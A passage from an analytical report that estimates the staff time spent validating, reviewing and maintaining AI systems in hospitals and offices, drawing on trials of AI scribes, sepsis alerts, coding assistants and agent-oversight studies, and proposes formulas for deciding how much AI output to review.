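A working system may also be useful for only a short time, so those hours are spread over fewer years. UW Health used one model to predict busy days in an emergency department, so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital increased its daily staffing and no longer needed the prediction. Spread over five years, 3,000 hours is 600 a year, about four times the upkeep for each additional model in the staffing estimate. Over two years, it is 1,500 a year.

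The formula should include only candidates that the organisation itself tested. Using the 2% from intensive care research would give 15,000 hours per working system, but hospitals never spent 300 hours validating most of those published models. The formula also assumes that a candidate fails during validation. Duke needed about 8,000 staff hours to get Sepsis Watch into use, so a system that fails after most of that work would take far more than 300 hours.

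Evaluating a system and then rejecting it can save staff time overall. A sepsis alert with as many false positives as Michigan's would need about 30 hours of review a week. If the alert did nothing for patients, a hospital that spent 300 hours finding this out and rejected it would avoid that much review work in ten weeks.

### Why published gains look larger

Hospitals rarely publish the time savings of a system they abandoned, so published gains come mostly from systems that stayed in use. If a hospital tests ten systems, and one saves 2,000 staff hours a year while the others save nothing, the published result is 2,000 hours. A hospital about to test a similar system should expect an average saving of 200 hours a year, because it doesn't know in advance whether its system will succeed. The successful system takes about two months to make up for the 300 hours spent validating it, but 18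 months to make up for the 3,000 hours spent on all ten.

Chance exaggerates the gains further. A short pilot can go well because the staff were unusually keen or the month was quiet, and managers are more likely to keep a system after a good pilot. Some of the gain then disappears in ordinary use, even though the system has not changed.

The evidence from early trials of AI in intensive care is selective. Van de Sande and colleagues found ten clinical studies, seven of which reported significant improvements for patients. In one non-randomised trial, hospital deaths related to sepsis fell by 60%. But the ten studies made up only 2% of the 494 reviewed, and nobody knows how the other models would have performed, so these trials can't show whether AI usually helps. The reviewers could not determine why the sepsis model had reached a clinical trial when most models had not.

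This bias is probably weaker for products in wide use, because outside researchers have a reason to test them and publish bad results. Several teams did so with the first version of the Epic sepsis model. For a less familiar product, a buyer can ask the vendor how many sites started a pilot and how many still use the system, and then talk to a site that stopped using it.

### Whether oversight cost stops projects

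Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals can find AI hard to adopt partly because of the labour needed to manage it, including governance and continual monitoring, but it does not measure how often this prevents adoption. The barriers that Berkhout and colleagues list include a lack of external validation, too few prospective tests, poor fit with clinical work, cumbersome legislation, slow adoption by clinicians, weak business cases and a lack of funding. They drew this list from earlier literature and did not ask why each model had stalled. A model may lack a validation study because validation cost too much, or because nobody wanted the model enough to test it.

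Company surveys mostly report problems other than oversight. S&P Global lists cost, privacy and trust as significant obstacles. The leading issues include budget limits and confidence in accuracy, which 29% of organisations identified. Doubts about accuracy relate most closely to oversight, because a system that people don't trust needs more checking, but a more accurate system might also resolve those doubts.

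In McKinsey's survey, one respondent in five said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. These costs include the fees for running the models, and the survey does not separate staff time spent on checking. The organisations that gained most from AI were about three times as likely as others to say costs had limited their use of coding agents. Running costs may therefore be more of a problem for organisations that already use AI heavily than for those whose projects have stalled.

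The reasons for abandoning a system vary. Upkeep was only part of the reason the hospital in Southeast Asia closed its chatbot. At UW Health, one system performed too poorly to deploy and another was no longer needed.

The cost of oversight can stop a project only if the organisation expects to pay it, and the interviews by Owens and colleagues suggest that many hospitals do not expect to. Generative AI also spread rapidly between 2024 and 2025, which would be unlikely if the cost of checking held most hospitals back.

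The cost of validating models may matter more for small hospitals. In 2024, 50% of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, used predictive AI, compared with 80% of other hospitals. After Richwine and colleagues adjusted the 2025 data for size, ownership, finances and other differences, critical access hospitals were still 8 percentage points less likely to use predictive AI, but no less likely to use generative AI. This may be because a predictive model needs specialists to validate it, while clinicians check an AI scribe's drafts as part of their existing work. Hospitals that belonged to a larger system were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than independent ones. They can share validation staff, but also software and purchasing, and the survey cannot separate these advantages.

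None of these sources counts projects that ended because oversight cost too much. Oversight cost is a plausible reason for a small hospital to decline a predictive model, but the evidence does not show that it is the main reason models stall.

### Vendor models and local testing

Vendor products often spread before anyone outside the company has tested them properly. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version of the Epic sepsis model, and several independent studies later found it performed poorly. Wong and colleagues found that the second version performed better than the first at all four health systems they studied and at every threshold. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first.

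The Stanford team expected a repeat audit to take 75 hours. At that rate, the 95 organisations would spend about 7,100 hours in total if each did one local audit, or almost 55,000 if each of their 731 hospitals did its own. Hospitals could share the analysis code and the sample-size calculations, so some of this work would be duplication. But one central test could not replace the local ones, because the model produces far more false positives at some hospitals than at others.

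Many hospitals skip at least some of this testing. Nong and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. MedTech Dive reported that 61% of those hospitals had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives updated figures from the 2024 survey. The percentages are of hospitals that used predictive AI.

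| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models | Respondent did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71%, while the share that evaluated at least some hardly changed (80% to 82%). The 61% in Health Affairs is close to the 2023 figure for all or most models, so the other 39% probably include many hospitals that had tested some of their models.

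In 2024, 82% of respondents said their hospital evaluated at least some models for accuracy and 15% did not know, which leaves about 3% who said it evaluated none. The 15% is more worrying, because the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT. In 74% of hospitals, several groups or people were accountable for evaluation, most often a dedicated committee or department leaders. Sharing accountability can bring in more expertise, but it can also lead to the responsibility vacuum that Owens and colleagues describe.

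The percentages don't show how thorough the checks were. A hospital that spent 100 hours on an audit and one that looked briefly at a few results could both answer yes. About half of the hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences such as size and region, but not for the possibility that better-organised hospitals might have been more likely to reply. Some AI may also go uncounted. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that UW Health's committee may not know about algorithms that vendors include in larger products without marketing them as AI.

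Little of this checking helps other hospitals. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found consistent recommendations for monitoring after deployment but little mature evidence from systems in routine care. Without published results from other sites, a hospital that buys a widely used model has to do most of the testing itself or rely on the vendor's figures.

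## Testing whether oversight cancels the time saved

Once a hospital has estimated the hours it will spend on review, missed cases and upkeep, it can compare them with the time the system saves. Net time saved is the time a task took without AI, minus the time people spend requesting, reviewing and repairing the AI's output, minus the task's share of upkeep:

net minutes per task = time without AI − request − review − (share needing repair × repair time) − (yearly upkeep hours × 60 ÷ tasks per year)

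In a hypothetical case, a routine letter and a complex report each take 30 minutes to write by hand. An AI system drafts either 10,000 letters or 10,000 reports a year and needs 1,000 hours of upkeep, or six minutes per document.

| Minutes per document | Routine letter | Complex report |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 30 | 30 |
| Request | 2 | 2 |
| Review | 8 | 15 |
| Repair, averaged over all drafts | 3 (15% need 20 minutes) | 10 (40% need 25 minutes) |
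| **Saved before upkeep** | **17** | **3** |
| Upkeep | 6 | 6 |
| **Net time saved** | **11** | **−3** |

Over a year, using AI saves 1,833 hours on the letters but adds 500 hours on the reports. The time saved would offset the upkeep at about 3,500 letters a year, but for the reports it would take 20,000 a year.

The time without AI has to include any checking that people already did. If a senior colleague used to spend ten minutes checking each report, the time without AI is 40 minutes, and the system saves seven minutes per report instead of adding three.

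The formula also gives everyone's minutes equal weight, regardless of pay. Suppose a junior employee at $40 an hour used to write the report alone, and a senior employee at $80 an hour now reviews the draft. Before upkeep, the organisation saves three minutes per report, but the labour cost rises from $20 to $28.

The formula leaves out errors that nobody catches. Skimming the letters in four minutes instead of eight raises the net saving from 11 minutes to 15, even if serious mistakes get through. A measured saving therefore means little without some measure of quality.

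### Alerts and screening

Many alert systems don't save time, so oversight has no saving to cancel. Nobody at Duke phoned emergency doctors with risk scores before Sepsis Watch, so the nurses' calls were new work. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, cites a study in which a sepsis alert increased workload. A hospital accepts this work in the hope of treating patients earlier, so it should divide the hours spent on it by the number of patients helped.

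Alerts help fewer patients than they correctly flag, because doctors have often already recognised the illness. At Michigan, staff would spend 156 hours reviewing alerts for every 10,000 encounters, and 246 of the flagged patients would have sepsis. If one in ten of those patients got treatment earlier because of the alert (an invented share), staff would spend a little over six hours on review for each patient helped, plus time on upkeep. Whether that is a good use of staff time depends on whether earlier treatment prevents deaths, but either way the alerts would take more staff time than they save.

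AI can save time when it takes over part of a review that staff already do, like the heart-monitor filter. The best trial evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI scored each mammogram's risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, and all of them could use the AI's marks. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2023, after the first 80,033 women, that radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the comparison group, or 44% fewer with AI. They found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, and called back slightly more women (2.2% against 2.0%).

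The trial recorded the number of readings but not the time they took. At an assumed 50 readings an hour, the difference is about 740 hours, and a screening service would still have to subtract the time spent on upkeep. Much of this saving was possible because two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, and a country that uses only one has no second reading to remove.

### Trials of ambient scribes

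Studies of ambient scribes usually use the medical record system's logs to measure how long clinicians spend on notes. This time includes correcting the draft, so the reported saving already accounts for most of the review and repair, but not for upkeep.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports the results of the trial at UW Health, in which 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants got access to an AI scribe in three waves, in random order. Those still waiting served as the comparison group. Time spent on notes fell by 0.34 hours (about 20 minutes) per eight-hour day, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 26 minutes, after the researchers removed the highest 0.5% of values, which they attributed to converting the logs to an eight-hour day. Work outside normal hours fell by about 11 minutes after a similar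 correction, but that could have been due to chance. According to Consultant360, the published paper gives the saving on notes as 0.36 hours. UW Health rounds it up to 30 minutes in its press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*.

Savings were smaller at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes or to their usual methods for two months. Physicians using Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the comparison group. For those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot, the difference was 1.7%, too small to distinguish from chance. Time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds without any scribe, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.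 That 23-second difference would add up to about eight minutes over 20 visits.

The effect was small partly because physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If Nabla made no difference to the other visits, it cut note time by roughly a third in the visits where physicians used it. But they may have chosen the visits where it would help most, so using it in every visit might not triple the saving.

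Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues' *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, the largest of these studies, was not randomised. It compared 1,809 clinicians who got a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, documentation time fell by 16 minutes and total time in the medical record fell by 13 minutes. Work outside normal hours did not change significantly. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation. At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so users may have differed from their colleagues in ways the analysis could not correct for.

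In the staffing estimate for 20 models, the work attributable to the scribe, including its own audit and updates, comes to about 1,000 hours a year for 1,200 users, or 50 minutes per user. A clinician who sees patients one day a week, 46 weeks a year, and saves 13 minutes each day would save about ten hours a year. Upkeep would not cancel that saving even if the estimate were several times too low.

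A small pilot with intensive checking can produce the opposite result. Before the UW Health trial, professional coders spent roughly 40 hours a week reviewing notes by hand while 20 clinicians used the scribe. If each clinician saved 20 minutes a day, five days a week, they saved about 33 hours a week in total. The coders' time probably cost less than the clinicians', and their review uncovered a serious fault in the template. But a hospital that compared only the hours in those weeks would have concluded that oversight cancelled out the time saved. By January 2026 the scribe had 556 users, so the same amount of checking would have taken up only a small part of the time saved.

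### More patients or fewer paid scribes

Clinicians can also use the time saved to see more patients. In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, clinicians with a scribe saw 0.49 more patients a week, which the researchers valued at $167 a month per clinician at Medicare's payment rates. The hospital has to pay for the licence and upkeep out of that income.

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), a working paper on a six-hospital health network, reports a much larger gain. The network gave physicians access to the scribe Abridge at different times. Their monthly billed output, in the units that US health systems use to measure and pay for doctors' work, rose by about 20%. Physicians had five or six more appointments a month, compared with about two more in the five-system study. They also had about three more visits a month billed at the two highest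 levels of complexity.

Changes in paperwork can't easily explain the extra appointments. The rise in complex visits is less certain, because a scribe that records more of the conversation can justify a higher bill for the same care. Aslim and colleagues argue that the visits were more complex and the notes merely captured this. They may be right, but billing data alone cannot separate the two explanations. Abridge supplied some of the data and gave administrative support.

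The same paper reports that physicians left 80% to 90% of the AI's text unchanged, and changed less of it as they gained experience. This could mean that the text needed less correction, or that physicians read it less carefully. The software lets a physician highlight a passage in the note and see the matching part of the transcript, which could shorten checking without making it less thorough. Measuring how often physicians did this would be useful.

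UW Health saved money more directly, by using fewer virtual human scribes. The number of its clinicians who used them fell from 250 to 35, and the cost of the scribes fell by $4.4 million, Afshar and Baumann report. The hospital has also cut $2 million from its budget because of the savings. The presentation does not subtract the cost of the AI licences from these savings.

For a doctor who already has a human scribe, however, switching to an AI scribe can mean more work. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites an emergency department where doctors spent 4.3 minutes on a note with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. The hospital no longer pays the human scribe's wage, but the doctor spends an extra 2.5 minutes on each patient. A test that compared the AI scribe only with typing would miss this extra time.

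Even when scribes are compared with typing, results from emergency departments disagree. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, found that documentation took 73 seconds less per patient (28%) with the scribe at Stanford, while the Inova logs showed no clear difference. Neither result is conclusive, because Stanford's physicians chose when to use the scribe and the Inova logs covered only editing time. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* combined studies of documentation time and found an average reduction with scribes, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include a substantial increase.

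Spending less time on documentation also doesn't guarantee a shorter visit. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* compared simulated primary care visits with and without an AI scribe. Documentation took up 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, but the whole visit, including reviewing and editing, was not significantly shorter.

### Handover notes, discharge letters and patient messages

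Nurses in Taiwan's hospitals write a handover document for most patients at the end of a shift. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, describe three hospitals that began generating drafts of these documents with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In September 2024, before the change, the average document took between 3.5 and 4.3 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift. In the following three months it took between 1.2 and 2.5 minutes, including the seconds the software needed to write the draft. Nurses spent one to two minutes of that reviewing and correcting the drafts, and edited between 51% and 86% of them. Oversight was therefore the largest part of the remaining work, but the nurses still finished sooner than before.

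The estimated saving of 474 to 981 hours a month is probably too low. Chen and colleagues multiplied the minutes saved by the number of patients, about 22,000 a month, but nurses write a new document for the same patient on each shift. The logs contain at least 107,000 documents a month. The saving in the study's statistical model is 63 seconds per document, which comes to nearly 1,900 hours a month. The simple averages differ by about two minutes, which would make the total even higher.

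The system costs $1,871 to $2,464 a month to run, or about two cents a document. At the study's value of $10 for an hour of nursing time, that equals six to eight seconds of work. The study does not count the staff who maintain the system, but maintenance would have to occupy three full-time employees to cancel even the lowest estimate of the saving.

The comparison is the weak point because it has only one month of data from before the change and no group that carried on without AI. Under the old method, nurses also often stopped halfway through a document to look up information or attend to a patient. If some of those interruptions were counted as writing time, the method looks slower than it was. These problems are unlikely to explain all of a saving this large, but a hospital copying the system should not count on halving its own documentation time.

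Evidence on review by senior staff comes from the German eye clinic. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026) followed 27 junior doctors and 15,615 discharge letters there. A small language model suggested the next sentence as the doctor typed the letter's conclusion. Senior doctors checked every letter, as they always had, and sent it back until it was right. Doctors who used the AI sped up from 39.5 to 46.7 words a minute, and those who did not sped up from 41.8 to 44.4. For a 100-word conclusion, that saves about 23 seconds with the AI and eight without.

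Letters by AI users went through an average of 1.36 rounds of senior review before the change and 1.26 after it. In the comparison group the average fell from 1.27 to 1.23, and the difference between the groups' trends could have been due to chance. So there is no sign that juniors saved time by passing mistakes to their seniors. But Heilmeyer and colleagues counted rounds of review, and senior doctors could have spent longer on each round without changing the count. The doctors also chose their own group, and 13 of the 16 in the comparison group had tried the AI and given it up, so the result describes doctors who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

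AI-drafted replies to patients' messages have saved less time. In a 2024 study at the University of California, San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with AI drafts spent 22% longer reading messages, wrote replies that were 18% longer, and took no less time to reply. Garcia and colleagues' 2024 study of a pilot at Stanford also found no change in reply time, and clinicians there used only about one draft in five. Many replies to patients are short, so a draft saves little writing, and the clinician has to read the draft as well as the message. The Stanford clinicians did report that the work felt less burdensome, a benefit that the formula leaves out but a hospital may value.

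### Software developers

For several years, the best-known figure on AI and programming was that developers finished a task 55% faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The figure came from GitHub's own researchers, who asked 95 developers to build a simple web server (*Vibe Coding*, 2026). The task was short and self-contained, with little existing code to understand or break.

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied developers doing real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 bugs and features they intended to work on, in projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to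 make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

Checking and repair explain part of the loss. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its code, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). They also knew their projects so well that they were quick without AI. The measured time includes the time developers spent making changes after a colleague's review, but not the colleague's own time.

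This result is out of date because the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models from before agents could reliably carry out long tasks alone. METR (2026) began repeating the experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more).

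Both intervals include zero, but the true savings were probably larger than these averages. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Others refused to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have contributed. Some ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. METR considers the data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement and is redesigning its studies.

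Savings also depend on who does the work. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a randomised trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which productivity rose by 26% on average. Junior developers gained most, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. Field trials like this often count finished pieces of code. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise such counts without more work getting done, for example if developers split a job into smaller pieces. The counts also exclude the time senior colleagues spend checking the juniors' additional code.

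Some of the repair work may come later. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to program a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly, and the others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines. The students with the agent finished faster, and their programs met more of the requirements. But they then did much worse than the chatbot group on questions about their own code, even though they could review every change before accepting it.

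All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did not do much better, despite starting from better code, and they did worse than non-users whose first programs were equally good. Students who copied the instructions into the agent and accepted its edits automatically tended to understand least. The study used GPT-4.1, an older model, and a newer agent could have added the features too. The result matters most where a person must eventually step in, because someone who doesn't understand the code will take longer to find a fault in it.

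*Vibe Coding* cites company-level data on 22,000 developers from the analytics firm Faros, in which review time, bugs and incidents grew faster than output. These figures can't show that AI caused the increase, since companies that adopt AI quickly may also be changing much else. They do suggest checking review time, bugs and incidents when individual developers report large savings but the company delivers no faster.

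### Office work and remembered savings

The most useful evidence on ordinary office work comes from *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). The study surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, accountants and software developers, and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour of Denmark's 37-hour week, but their recorded hours and pay did not change measurably.

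Chatbots had also created new tasks for about 8% of the workers, including some who did not use them. Some teachers, for example, had to check whether pupils had used a chatbot for their homework. Teachers who don't use chatbots themselves take on this work without saving any time, and a test limited to users would miss it. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when the systems were much weaker and users less practised than today. Workers also reported the time saved from memory, although the data on hours and pay came from records.

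People's recollections are a poor measure of how much time they saved. Most physicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reported that a scribe saved them hours a week, but the logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. In a study AJMC published in January 2026, the vast majority of physicians with a scribe thought it had saved them time, but the largest measured savings went to those who had previously spent the most time on notes. People may be reporting that the work has become less tiring, which is a different benefit from saving time.

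In a May survey of technical workers' use of AI, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast and to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been. Reported speed may have risen more than value because people were using AI for jobs that were not worth doing before.

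Surveys about time lost to oversight have the same weakness, and most come from companies with something to sell. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, reported in 2026 that nearly 40% of the time AI saves goes on rework, based on a survey of 3,200 people. Taken literally, this means that workers keep more than 60% of the time saved, though news reports often present the figure as evidence against AI. If respondents had already subtracted their checking time when they estimated the hours saved, the survey also counts some of the rework twice.

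In 2025, BetterUp, a coaching company, and researchers at Stanford asked 1,150 US office workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but that the recipient has to sort out. Forty per cent had received some in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. People remember irritating cases more easily than drafts that needed no attention, and the survey had no comparison with poor work that colleagues had written themselves. It does show that recipients spend time that the sender's time records would miss. Sage's survey of finance staff and Glean's figures on "botsitting", or minding AI tools, also rely on recalled time, and both companies sell software. None of these surveys is reliable enough to supply a number for a business case.

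### What better models could change

Almost all the systems in these trials are now old. The UCLA trial ended in January 2025, the Taiwanese hospitals used a 2024 model, and the German clinic's model was tiny by current standards. The complex report, which loses three minutes once upkeep is counted, shows how much each possible improvement would matter.

| Change to the complex report | Net minutes saved |
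|---|---|
| No change | −3 |
| Request takes 1 minute instead of 2 | −2 |
| Review takes 7.5 minutes instead of 15 | 4.5 |
| 20% of drafts need repair instead of 40% | 2 |
| Repair takes 12.5 minutes instead of 25 | 2 |
| Upkeep takes 500 hours a year instead of 1,000 | 0 |

Better models most directly reduce the share of drafts that need repair. Software can also catch some errors before anyone sees the draft. Aslim and colleagues report that Abridge's checker detected 97% of invented statements in the company's own tests, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. Repair time could fall too if the AI makes the corrections itself, although someone then has to check the new version.

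Review offers the largest saving in the table but may be the slowest to shrink. Even if the share of drafts with a serious error drops from one in 20 to one in 200, a physician who has to find the errors still has to read every draft. Review gets shorter only if the software makes each statement quicker to verify or the organisation decides to read fewer drafts. It may even get longer, because a more capable system can do larger tasks and produce more text to review.

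Upkeep could rise or fall as models improve, because fewer faults mean fewer investigations but frequent new versions mean more testing. Afshar and Baumann describe checking usage data every two weeks for unexpected changes, because the vendor controls UW Health's scribe and gives the hospital no notice of sudden updates. Spreading the same upkeep over more tasks reduces the upkeep per task, even if the model doesn't improve.

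The time a task takes without AI may soon be the hardest figure to obtain. Developers in METR's study were already unwilling to work without AI, and people who rarely do a task by hand are likely to get slower at it, which would make the AI appear to save more time each year even if its output stayed the same. A hospital can avoid much of this problem by timing the work for several months before it switches the system on, then giving staff access in random order, as UW Health did, so that some can be timed while still working without it.

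## Deciding how much to check

In the complex report example, halving the review time saved more than any other improvement. An organisation can get the same reduction by asking staff to review only half the reports. The decision to do so should depend on how many errors the skipped reviews would have caught and how much harm those errors would do.

### A rule for when to review

A review is worth doing when:

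chance of an error × chance that the reviewer catches it × harm avoided > cost of the review

Suppose 2% of an AI system's drafts contain an error, reviewers catch 70% of the errors, and each catch avoids $500 of harm. A review is then worth 0.02 × 0.70 × $500, or $7 on average. If it takes three minutes at $60 an hour, it costs $3, so the organisation should review every draft. If only 0.5% of drafts contain an error, the same review is worth $1.75, less than it costs. (All these figures are invented.)

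| For 10,000 drafts | 2% contain an error | 0.5% contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 50 |
| Errors caught by full review | 140 | 35 |
| Harm avoided | $70,000 | $17,500 |
| Cost of full review | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| **Gain or loss** | **$40,000** | **−$12,500** |

Full review breaks even at an error rate of about 0.86%. Below that rate, the organisation should instead check a sample to see whether the error rate has risen. The errors caught won't cover the cost of the sample, because each review still costs $3 and avoids only $1.75 of harm. If staff check 500 of the 10,000 drafts, at a cost of $1,500, they will find about two errors if the rate is still 0.5% and about seven if it has climbed to 2%. An organisation that returned to full review after finding five or more errors would notice that rise 83% of the time and react to a false alarm about 3% of the time. Rarer errors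 need much larger samples, as the search for missed sepsis cases showed.

Many organisations will struggle to put a price on harm. They can instead calculate how much harm the average error would have to do for full review to be worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.5%, that threshold is $857, and managers may find it easier to judge whether their average error does more harm than that.

### Rare disasters and unknown error rates

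A small chance of severe harm can change how much an organisation should check. Suppose one error in 1,000 does $1 million of harm and the others still do $500. The average harm triples to about $1,500, and a review is worth $5.25 even at an error rate of 0.5%, so the organisation should check everything after all. But with 10,000 drafts and 50 errors a year, it would expect such an error only once in 20 years. A pilot would almost certainly not include one, so the organisation can't measure how often these errors occur, even though its decision depends on it.

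One response is to set a separate limit for severe failures. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing the cheapest review policy that reaches a required level of reliability. An organisation can add a cap on the probability of a particular severe event, or on the average loss in the worst cases, so that many cheap successes cannot make up for a disaster. Someone still has to estimate how likely the disaster is, and may have to base that estimate on incidents elsewhere.

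For a new system, even the ordinary error rate is unknown. If 100 drafts contain no errors, the true rate could still be 3%, because at that rate about 1 in 20 batches of that size would contain none. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors and find none in the batch, the true rate could be just over 4%, and each review would then be worth $15. It therefore makes sense to review everything at first and cut back as evidence accumulates. Drift can make the evidence outdated, so some checking has to continue.

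### How many errors reviewers catch

The 70% catch rate is also an assumption, and real reviewers may do worse. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents make this worse, because users have to approve so many steps that they stop paying attention, and because they gradually lose the skills they need to notice a mistake. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research from several fields, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

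In three studies, researchers from Microsoft and the University of Washington measured how well people check an agent's work (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). In each study, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and lists its steps.

In the opening study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could correct the agent and try again, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended in a wrong result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

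The researchers then asked people to judge finished answers using different summaries. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. The checklist took longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

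The final study compared Magentic-UI's ordinary display with a new one built around the checklist. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73%) with the ordinary display and 37 (77%) with the new one. The reported averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

At a catch rate of 54%, the review in the example is worth $5.40 instead of $7, which is still more than it costs. It breaks even at 30%. If reviewers catch only 10% of errors, each review is worth $1, but the organisation still pays for the full three minutes. Managers may also relax other precautions because they believe someone has checked the work.

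These catch rates are rough because the studies were small. They may also be too high for everyday work. At least half of the answers participants judged in the later studies were wrong, and someone who expects two errors in 100 drafts may look less carefully. Several participants also said they would put in less effort in everyday life. Specialists checking familiar work might do better. An organisation can measure its own catch rate by planting known errors among the items for review and removing any that reviewers miss before the work goes out. Fifty planted errors would give the rate to within about 13 percentage points.

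Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can therefore make the results worse. If reviewers in the example wrongly change 1 in 100 correct drafts, and each change does $500 of harm, they add an average of $4.90 of harm per draft. This reduces the value of the review from $7 to $2.10 per draft, so full review is no longer worth what it costs.

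### Higher thresholds and smaller samples

The simplest way to cut review is to raise the threshold for an alert. The cost of doing so depends on the alerts that disappear, which are usually less accurate than the average alert. At Michigan, 188 of every 1,000 patients set off the sepsis alert and 25 of them had sepsis. Suppose a higher threshold removed 80 of those alerts, including four correct ones. At five minutes each and $60 an hour, the hospital would save $400 of staff time. If the alerts would have brought earlier treatment to one in ten of the four patients, the hospital would save about $1,000 for each patient who loses that benefit. (The 80 alerts, the four patients and the one in ten are all invented.)

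If staff have begun to ignore alerts because there are so many, raising the alert threshold could increase the share they act on and help more patients overall. The risk is that the system may miss more cases, which is especially serious when the illness is life-threatening. Muting repeat alerts carries a similar risk.

An AI agent can also state how confident it is in each result, and the organisation can send only the doubtful ones to a person. Chatrath and colleagues calculate reliability in this way:

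reliability = share accepted without review × accuracy of that share + share reviewed × accuracy after review

Suppose 70% of an agent's results are accepted without review and 85% of those are right, while reviewers get 90% of the remaining cases right. Overall reliability is 86.5%. If reviewers get only 60% right, it drops to 77.5%. To reach a target of 80%, they would need to get about 68% right. An organisation can work out this minimum before launch and test its reviewers against it.

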